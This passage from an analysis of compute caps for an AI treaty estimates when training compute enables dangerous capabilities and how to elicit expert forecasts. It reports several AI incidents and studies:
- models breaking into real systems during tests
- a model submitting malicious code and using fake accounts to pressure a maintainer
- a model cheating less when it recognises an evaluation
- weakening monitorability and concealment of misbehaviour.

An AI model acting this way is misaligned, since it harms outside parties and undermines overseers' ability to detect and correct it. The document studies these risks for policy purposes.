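To test Mythos 5.2 against the higher threshold, Anthropic had teams, some of them experts, use it on demanding scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of the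 threshold but wanted Anthropic to specify what result would have crossed it.

MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's judgement relied mostly on exercises like these, in which people work with the model. Such exercises are slow and expensive, so evaluators run them on a few leading models rather than on a series of models trained with different amounts of compute. The results can show whether a particular model is dangerous, but not how dangerous capability changes with training compute, which is needed to estimate C*.

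### Cyberattacks

There is real-world evidence on cyberattacks. In early November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that companies were fixing software flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

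Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of the hacking tools, Artex. The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

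These attackers don't seem to need the best models, so C* for faster and cheaper versions of ordinary attacks is probably well below the compute of the largest training runs. But few people would ban training to prevent attacks that good security practice already stops. Preventing an attack that disabled a country's power supply would be a much stronger reason for a ban, but we can learn little from reports of ordinary attacks about how much training compute a model would need to enable one.

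Tests of the best models are more worrying. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. This result and Claude Mythos Preview's earlier jump in exploiting flaws suggest that an estimate of C* for serious cyberattacks could become too high within months.

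Reports of attacks also lag behind what models can do, because attackers have to adopt a new model and victims have to notice and report the attacks. If treaty members waited for a rise in attacks before lowering the cap, people would already have the models used in those attacks.

### Automated AI research

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do one part of AI research, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. Each model described experiments for a separate coding agent to carry out. It had 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip for each of eight tasks. They also recruited 24 human experts to do the same work, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

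Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the human experts with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The formula that Thomas Kwa cites for the speed of research gives a rough idea of the effect. If every experiment in a laboratory needed 2.3 times less compute, research would go about 2.3^0.45, or 1.45, times as fast. If efficiency kept doubling every three months for another year, it would be about 37 times the experts', and research would go about five times as fast.

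There are good reasons to expect less than that. Jaffe and Sherburn chose small tasks that are quick to score, and did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

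The researchers also found no truly new idea among 540 of the models' official submissions. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this isn't good evidence of a fundamental limit in the models. The tasks probably reward carefully recombining known methods, and much ordinary AI research may too.

Companies and outside evaluators disagree about whether models have reached the dangerous level. In July Anthropic said that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but says the models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared its AI-research threshold crossed with Mythos 5.2, given METR's estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled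 in speed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Forecasters who use a company's threshold therefore need to say which version they mean.

### Escape from human control

An AI escapes human control only if it is able to escape and acts in ways that lead to escape. Training compute mainly affects the ability, and C* concerns only the ability, so F(c) for this danger is higher than the chance that a model trained with compute c would escape.

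Evaluators currently judge the two mostly together. In July, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" for Opus 5. By November it rated the risk for Mythos 5.2 as "low", one step higher, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. These ratings also depend on monitoring and other safeguards inside the company, so they would not hold for the same model run by a careless developer. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

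Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got into real computer systems outside the tests. Most of these break-ins took little skill and used basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys. Entering one poorly protected system is much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut the model down. Still, these cases show that when AI becomes dangerous depends partly on how well people secure their computers, which an estimate based only on the model's ability would miss.

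Of the four dangers, escape has the weakest evidence tying it to a particular number of FLOP. No one has observed it, evaluators can't safely test the whole process, and the tests they can run miss some dangers.

### Models trained on biological sequences

All of the evidence so far concerns general models, most of which learn mainly from text and code. Other models learn from DNA or protein sequences, and the revoked US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them. A curve fitted to general models is almost useless for predicting what these models can do. A sequence model might score zero on every test in the Epoch Capabilities Index and still help a skilled biologist design something dangerous.

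Its onset is also less likely to move with the others, because progress in language models may not carry over to it. Suppose its median is 10^25.5 FLOP, again with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and that it is independent of the three onsets in the table. If those three move together, adding it raises the chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough for at least one dangerous capability from 2.3% to 8.8%.

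Lowering the cap for everyone would address this, but it would also heavily restrict general models. A separate limit for sequence models, like the one in the US order, would avoid that. However, inspectors would then have to know what data a developer was using, which a single cap for all models does not require.

Exemptions could make the problem worse. MIRI's draft treaty leaves room to exempt uses such as medical technology, and a drug developer may have good reasons to train a large model on biological sequences. Negotiators would need a separate estimate of C* for such runs before exempting them from the general cap.

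### Do misuse risks belong on the list?

One could reasonably object that misuse calls for safeguards and that only loss of control justifies banning a training run. A company can refuse dangerous requests, monitor its users and restrict who gets access. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions, Fable 5 with stronger safeguards and Mythos 5 with weaker ones. The objection also fits the purpose of MIRI's cap, which is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence.

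If the onsets in the example move together, accepting the objection raises the cap at a 5% risk tolerance from 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP for all three dangers to about 7 × 10^25 FLOP for escape alone. That is a factor of about 30, whereas changing whether the onsets are independent or move together changed the cap by a factor of only 1.3.

The objection is strongest for ordinary cyberattacks, since better security would prevent nearly all of those the NCSC has seen. It is weaker for biological weapons, where one success could be catastrophic and defences take longer to build. Safeguards also work only while the developer controls the model, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove them. The NCSC's report shows that attackers already use open models. Biological misuse belongs on the list unless the treaty also keeps dangerous models from being published or stolen.

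Automated AI research fits neither category. The company that builds the model wants to use it for research itself, so safeguards against outside users don't slow that research. The research also lowers C* for every other danger, including escape, so someone who cares only about loss of control still has a strong reason to keep it on the list. In the example, keeping it there would put the cap at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for escape alone.

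## How much probability belongs far below the median

The caps in that example assume that every onset follows a normal curve. Analysts can check the middle of the curve against benchmark trends and rival estimates, but several orders of magnitude below the median, they have almost no evidence to check it with. The probability there depends mostly on the formula they picked.

### Three curves with the same middle

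Suppose three analysts agree that danger-onset compute (C*) has a median of 10^28 FLOP and a scale (a measure of spread) of two orders of magnitude. The first uses a normal curve for the exponent. The second uses a Student t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has much thicker tails. The third uses a mixture that gives the normal curve 90% of the weight and spreads the other 10% evenly over exponents from 22 to 32.

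| Chance that C* is below | Normal | Student t | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 16% | 20% | 18% |
| 10^24 | 2.3% | 7% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 0.13% | 2.9% | 0.12% |
| 10^20 | 0.003% | 1.4% | 0.003% |

The normal and t curves nearly agree at 10^26 FLOP, but they differ by a factor of three at 10^24 and by a factor of more than twenty at 10^22. Evidence about the middle of the distribution won't settle which curve is right. The normal curve puts the middle half of its probability between 10^26.7 and 10^29.3 FLOP, the t curve between 10^26.5 and 10^29.5, and nobody can estimate C* precisely enough to tell those ranges apart.

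A normal curve on a log scale makes sense if C* is the product of many independent factors, because their errors then add on that scale. Cotra's formula is a product of this kind, but the curve is justified only if the analyst knows how uncertain each factor is and hasn't left any out.

The t curve suits a forecaster who is unsure of the spread. Estimating the spread from only four past errors gives a t curve with three degrees of freedom, because four errors are too few to rule out a much larger spread. Forecasters of C* have no past errors, since nobody has measured an onset, so even three degrees of freedom may be too many. The t curve's weakness is that it has no lower limit, so it gives some probability to absurdly small training runs.

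The mixture is defensible when the analyst can say how likely the main argument is to be wrong and where C* might lie in that case. Both are guesses, but other people can see and dispute them.

### When the argument itself is wrong

The case for thick tails comes largely from work on rare disasters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

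P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the real risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate.

Even careful physics sometimes has serious flaws. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of the isotope lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside.

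Very small probabilities deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, but no one can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

Some estimates of C* have the same problem. The time-horizon calculation for a working year of software tasks gave a median of 10^29.4 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.1 orders of magnitude. Taken literally, that curve gives a one-in-two-million chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the straight line or some other part of the argument is wrong, and that C* would then be spread evenly, per order of magnitude, between 10^22 and 10^32 FLOP. The chance rises to 2%, about 40,000 times higher. Nearly all of that 2% comes from two guesses,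 the 10% chance of error and the range of C* if the argument is wrong.

Ten percent doesn't seem too high for this field. The AI Futures Model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speedup at Anthropic, and the model's team calculated that the speedup had happened within three months.

Extra uncertainty can raise an estimate of one in two million much more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. Ord and colleagues accept that for middling probabilities, extra uncertainty might just as well lower the risk.

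A better answer is to find a second argument that doesn't share the flaws of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is only a 1% chance that both are. The collider's safety report used three arguments in sequence, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. This is hard to do with estimates of C*. The biological anchors and the scaling laws give upper bounds, so neither helps to show that a small run is safe, and the trend forecasts rely on many of the same benchmarks and models.

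### Growth in compute as repeated attempts

Davidson (2021) derives a thick-tailed curve from very few assumptions in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He wanted to know what someone should believe about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before looking at what existing models can do. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. In one version of his framework, each 1% increase in the size of the largest training run to date counts as an attempt to build AGI, and every attempt has the same unknown chance of success.

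The simplest rule for this situation, which goes back to Laplace, gives the first attempt a 50% chance. Davidson thought this far too high for an ambitious technology and replaced it with a much lower figure. With his preferred settings, the chance that the first success comes on attempt n is approximately

P(n) ≈ β / (β + n)²,

where β is the median number of attempts needed. Adding up these chances gives n / (n + β). Each order of magnitude contains about 231 rises of 1%, so we can rewrite the result in terms of FLOP. If d is the number of orders of magnitude from the starting point to c, and m is the number from the starting point to the median, then

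F(c) = d / (d + m).

Davidson's version based on evolution starts at 10^21 FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized model for two weeks, and has a median of 10^41. The median is 20 orders of magnitude above the start, so m is 20 and F(10^24) is 3/23, or 13%. A normal curve with the same median and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude would put only 0.03% of the probability below 10^24 FLOP.

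The starting point strongly affects the lower tail. Starting at 10^18 FLOP raises F(10^24) to 21%, and starting at 10^23 lowers it to 5%. Moving the median down to 10^35 raises F(10^24) only to 18%.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the framework, called the approach useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the trials need not be real events, because the resulting curve can be read as a belief about how much compute is needed. Dividing the trials into smaller ones also doesn't change his results. This is easier to see in the FLOP version, where only the starting point and the median remain.

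He also conceded that the curve overstates the earliest attempts' chance of success. To correct for this, he supposed that AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own curve. With two achievements and the median still at 10^41 FLOP, F(10^24) falls from 13% to 7%.

Both figures show that an analyst who starts out almost completely ignorant shouldn't put just a tiny probability far below the median. They aren't estimates of today's risk, because they concern AGI rather than a narrower danger and leave out everything researchers have learned from testing models.

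Under this curve, failed runs are also weaker evidence than one might expect. The chance that the next order of magnitude will be enough starts at 4.8%. It would still be 3.7% if methods had not changed and every run up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP had failed.

### What a safe record rules out

In Davidson's formula, a failed attempt counts as proof that the run was too small. But a run may have been large enough to produce dangerous capabilities without anyone finding out.

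Let p be the prior chance that C* lies below the largest run on record, and let q be the chance that the danger would have shown itself by now if it did. After a record with no sign of danger, the probability that C* lies below that size is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

If p is 30% and q is 80%, this comes to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%. The record therefore lowers the probability in the lower tail by nearly three-quarters.

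| Chance that danger would have shown itself | Chance that C* is still below the record, from a prior of 30% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

Epoch AI made a gradual version of this update to account for the absence of transformative AI, which would be hard to overlook if it existed. The value of q matters much more for narrower dangers, which are easier to overlook.

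Confidence that a training run is not dangerous should be higher for small runs than for large ones. If 10^23 FLOP were enough for some dangerous capability, people would have had hundreds of models and several years in which to discover it. Only a few models have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of those are recent.

Suppose the danger would have shown itself with 95% probability if C* were below 10^24 FLOP and with 60% probability if it were between 10^24 and 10^26. Because it has not appeared, F(10^26) falls from the first table's 16% to 6.2% for the normal curve and from 20% to 6.3% for the t curve. F(10^24) falls to 0.1% and 0.4%, respectively. For methods that developers have already tried at these sizes, the record of safe training runs can change these probabilities more than the choice of curve does.

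The record should also change how much weight an analyst gives each curve. An analyst might start with equal weight on a curve that puts 40% of its probability below the record and one that puts 5% there. If q is 80%, the weight on the first curve drops from 50% to about 41%. Davidson shows that combining several curves without adjusting their weights produces contradictory probabilities.

### Why danger might not have shown itself

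An 80% chance of noticing may be too high, partly because the record contains only models that developers chose to build, and C* describes what a competent developer could build. The leading companies try hard to make their models generally capable, so the record is good evidence about general ability. It is weaker evidence about biological weapons, because developers don't normally train a model to be as good as possible at making them.

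Evaluators can also miss an ability that is already there if they test with too small an inference budget or a poor setup.

Harm also takes time to appear. If the average delay between a dangerous model's release and the first visible harm were three years, with the same chance of harm every month, only 28% of dangerous models would have caused visible harm within a year, and 63% within three years. The absence of visible harm from a newly trained model is therefore weak evidence at first that the model is safe.

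A newer problem is that models recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how those choices changed.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are preliminary, because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment.

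These results concern how a model behaves, whereas C* concerns what it can do. They directly lower q for escape from human control, where evaluators look for bad behaviour. For hacking or biology, they matter only if models deliberately do worse on tests of ability, which none of these results shows. To tell whether a model recognises that it is being tested, evaluators now rely heavily on reading its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) warns that this recognition will be harder to spot as models get better at hiding it.

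There is also evidence for a high q. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) finds that current models are still fairly bad at concealing what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. In one case he links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. This advantage may not last. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, research for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

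The record also includes failures. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a hacking test in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off.

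An analyst therefore has to specify which danger has not yet occurred. AI has already attacked outsiders without permission, so training compute has passed C* for that danger, but no AI on record has survived a determined effort to shut it down. Smaller incidents are still useful, because people can check an estimate against them if it also predicts how often they should happen. Ord and colleagues recommend this test for any estimate of a rare disaster.

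The risk of human extinction is hard to estimate from the past, because anyone alive to look back will find no extinction. One safety argument for an American particle accelerator was that the Earth and other bodies had survived billions of years of similar natural collisions. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would see much the same thing even if such collisions usually destroyed planets. They corrected for this and still found a very low risk. Lesser AI disasters would leave witnesses, so their absence is ordinary evidence about how likely they are.

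### Later methods reopen the tail

A record of safe training runs covers only the methods developers had used by then. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a safe run of 10^26 FLOP is evidence about runs of 10^24 FLOP for a little over four years. After that, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves as much as the original 10^26 run did, and a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves as much as a run of 10^27 would have, which may be larger than any run on the record.

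In the example with a 30% prior, the 8% left below 10^26 FLOP would then lie below 10^24. If a negotiator had correctly estimated when signing the treaty that 10^24 FLOP had less than a 1% chance of being enough to train dangerous AI, that estimate would be too low four years later, even if nobody had broken the treaty.

Low estimates of the dangerous amount of training compute can also become plausible again without better pretraining, as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed. A year of safe use of GPT-4o was therefore poor evidence about what developers could make from a similar base. The same applies to every model that people can download and train further.

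### Can a thick tail justify any cap?

Critics rightly object that a thick tail can make the cap unreasonably low. Someone who uses the t curve and accepts a 1% risk would have to cap training at about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 chip performs in a little over two hours. Nobody has a reason to think such a run is dangerous. This cap comes from the curve's formula, and an analyst who wanted a lower one could choose a thicker tail.

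*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a general form of this objection, called "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities count, anyone who describes a big enough disaster can demand a ban on almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't support a ban on runs of 10^19 FLOP.

Ord and colleagues give a more useful reply. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. The risks of doing and not doing a large training run don't obviously cancel, because people can describe how the run might lead to disaster. Advanced AI might also prevent other disasters, which would offset part of the risk, but an exact balance would be a coincidence.

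Davidson faced a similar complaint, that his framework would give too much probability to events such as the coming of the Messiah. He answered that such events call for a lower chance of success on the first attempt, an earlier starting point, and more weight on the event being impossible. AGI is different because a serious scientific field is trying to build it and human beings show that general intelligence is possible.

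An analyst who puts probability far below the median should have to name a mechanism and say how large its effect could be. From a median of 10^28 FLOP, C* reaches 10^24 only if developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 10,000. The switch to transformers cut it by an estimated factor of 350 at 10^22 FLOP, and reasoning training was worth between 10 and 80 times as much compute. One more advance of each kind could be enough, and both happened within the past decade, so 10^24 FLOP is a real possibility over the life of a treaty. Reaching 10^20 FLOP would take a reduction by a factor of 100 million, or more than three advances as large as the transformer. A reasonable tail should therefore get much thinner between 10^24 and 10^20 FLOP, but the tail of the t curve falls only from 7% to 1.4%.

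This favours the mixture, because its extra probability comes from a stated chance of error and a stated range. Both are open to argument, but the probability at 10^24 FLOP doesn't depend very strongly on either. Halving the 10% weight lowers it from 4% to about 3%, and doubling the weight raises it to about 6%. Extending the range down to 10^20 FLOP gives about 5%.

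## How to question experts and combine their answers with models

An analyst can either choose the mixture's chance of error and its range for danger-onset compute (C*) alone or ask a panel of experts for them. The analyst must then combine the answers with the models' results.

No published study appears to have asked a panel how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model. The closest substitute is *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus about the largest training run before the world economy starts growing by more than 30% a year. Eight forecasters gave a combined estimate of 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, with a range from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39. In a version with nine forecasters, the combined estimate is 1.9 × 10^30. But the largest run before such growth could be much larger than the smallest run that would have been enough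 to cause it.

Manifold's prediction market *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?* is more closely tied to a dangerous capability, because ASL-3 is an Anthropic safety level for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Its six traders put 56% on the options of 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. The market's creator plans to count Claude Opus 4.5 as the first such model, but can't settle the bets until someone publishes a credible figure for its training compute. Even that figure would only be an upper bound on C*, because a more efficient developer might have needed less.

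### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on existential risk and related subjects and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. They predicted the price of computation, spending on the largest training run and efficiency gains in image recognition, but the organisers did not ask them how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would require.

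In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left her distribution for the compute requirement unchanged. Hadshar then did the same with Epoch AI's model, using both groups' answers.

| Forecast | Median year for TAI | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, her inputs | 2050 | 46% | not given |
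| Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs | about 2090 | 20% | 35% |
| Epoch AI's model, its inputs | 2036 | 70% | 76% |
| Epoch AI's model, experts' inputs | 2052 | 49% | 65% |
| Epoch AI's model, superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | 38% | 53% |
| Experts, asked directly | not given | not given | 16% |
| Superforecasters, asked directly | not given | not given | 3.75% |

The three rows for Epoch AI's model all use the same compute requirement, yet their medians are up to 29 years apart. An analyst therefore can't use a date alone to work out how much compute a forecaster thinks is necessary.

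The last row is the most informative because superforecasters' own inputs imply a 35% or 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but when asked directly they gave less than 4%. So they must reject some other part of the models. They may think TAI needs far more compute, or that enough compute would still not make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, the tournament's definition of TAI. A cap depends on how much compute TAI needs, which the tournament left out.

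Some of the inputs were wrong from the start. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in August 2022. They also expected spending on the largest run to grow by 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch AI's range, based on past growth, was 34% to 91%.

Wording affected the answers too. About 26% of superforecasters gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Their median chance of economic growth above 15% was 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, although the chance by the later date can't be lower. A discrepancy of that size hardly matters for a median, but it could easily double or halve a 1% chance in the lower tail.

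### The panels of 2025 and 2026

A small pilot by FRI and METR used effective compute as its unit. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute would triple in speed, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the median expert gave it 20.5% and the median superforecaster 18%.

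The two groups still disagreed widely about harm. For each of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. This is a good reason to ask panels about capabilities rather than "danger", because a question about danger would mix a disagreement about AI with a larger one about how the world would respond.

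*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger panel that FRI also runs. Every month, FRI questions the panel's AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, so researchers can follow how each person's views change. Most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies describe.

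*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of a spring 2026 survey. Both groups gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after May, it would have reached eight hours in late October 2026.

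Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 also soon looked too low. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even a forecast with a published outcome can be hard to score.

These cases suggest that panels underestimate the pace of AI. If so, their estimates of C* would tend to be too high. But *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, as progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace it projected. So an analyst has a stronger case for widening a panel's distribution than for shifting it by a fixed amount.

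*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covered compute thresholds but did not ask how high they should be, so it provides no estimates to pool. It had 166 experts rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Opinions varied most on whether some thresholds should use training compute at all. The statement that scaling laws should inform compute thresholds averaged only 0.31. These results show that experts have doubts about the methods for choosing a compute threshold.

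### A protocol for asking about C*

A better study would start with a question precise enough that experts who gave different answers would be disagreeing about the same thing. It might ask for the least training compute, in physical FLOP, that a competent developer using the methods of 1 January 2027 would need to produce a model that enables someone with a basic technical background to make a known biological weapon. The organisers would also have to specify whether the training total includes compute spent on teacher models and synthetic data, how much inference compute the user has, and that safeguards are off.

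Other capabilities are harder to define. METR's November 2026 tests included work that requires judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. One expert might count a model as an automated AI researcher if it can run experiments, while another would also require it to choose worthwhile ones. Their estimates of C* could differ by orders of magnitude for that reason alone.

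The question should also be about the event itself. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first report on the panel after a reader found an error connected with a question in which panellists had to predict other people's later judgements instead.

Each expert then answers privately. The interviewer first asks for a value that the expert thinks C* has only a 5% chance of falling below, then for a value it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and then for the quartiles. The median comes last because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. The interviewer should also ask for the chance that no amount of compute would be enough, because the expert would otherwise have to include that chance in the top of the range.

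Because a cap depends on the lower tail, it helps to ask experts both how much compute corresponds to a given probability and how probable it is that a given amount of compute is enough to make AI dangerous. If an expert puts the 5% quantile at 10^25 FLOP but gives 10^24 FLOP a 10% chance of being enough, the two answers contradict each other, and the interviewer can ask which one the expert wants to change.

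Next, the experts write down their reasons. In the pilot, METR found signs in the written reasons that participants had understood the threefold acceleration in different ways, which it could not have seen from the numbers alone. For C*, the experts should give the evidence behind their estimates and explain how a very small run could be dangerous.

The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts discuss them. Afterwards everyone answers again in private, so that nobody has to defend an earlier position or defer to a famous colleague. This is a version of the Delphi method, a standard way of running expert panels. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies from 2014 to 2024 on the future of AI. Discussion makes the experts' answers less independent, so the organisers should keep the first-round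 answers as well.

### Weighting experts by their record

The last step is to test the experts on calibration questions, whose answers only the organisers know. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the best-known way to turn the results into weights for each expert's answers.

Suppose each expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile for every test question. These divide the possible answers into four bins. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into the bins in the proportions p = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). If the observed proportions over N questions are s, the expert's calibration score is approximately

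P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, one true answer falls below the 5% quantile, four fall between that and the median, and five fall between the median and the 95% quantile, which gives a score of 0.68. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, so three true answers fall below the 5% quantile, two fall on each side of the median within the range, and three fall above the 95% quantile. That gives a score of 0.0018. Cooke multiplies each score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ranges, and drops experts who score below a cut-off. The second expert would need ranges almost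 400 times as informative as the first's to get the same weight, which never happens in practice.

Since ten questions can produce such extreme weights, it matters which questions are chosen. The METR pilot compared its forecasts with the participants' accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Those questions test whether people know how uncertain they are, but someone can be well calibrated about geography and overconfident about AI. Better questions would ask for a model's training compute when the developer has disclosed it only to the organisers, or for a new model's score on an unpublished benchmark. Anthropic's December disclosure would have made a good test, since outsiders had been overestimating the company's compute.

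### What a good protocol cannot fix

Few people know both how to train frontier models and how the dangerous tasks work. In the tournament, too few AI specialists answered the questions relevant to Cotra's model for their answers to be analyzed separately, and the METR pilot had eight experts. With groups that small, replacing two or three people could change the result.

Many of the most knowledgeable experts work for companies that a cap would restrict. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set received the second-highest agreement of the 98 statements, at 1.54. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, while other respondents averaged 0.79. This gap doesn't prove bias, because people in industry may know more about how poorly compute predicts risk.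 An organiser can ask participants to declare their interests and can report each group's answers separately, but excluding company staff would remove much of the relevant knowledge.

Secrecy limits what people outside the AI developers can know about training runs. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* is a question about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. It relies on developers' statements or, failing those, on Epoch AI's estimates. If forecasters are unsure how large today's training runs are, any error in their guesses will carry over into their estimates of C*.

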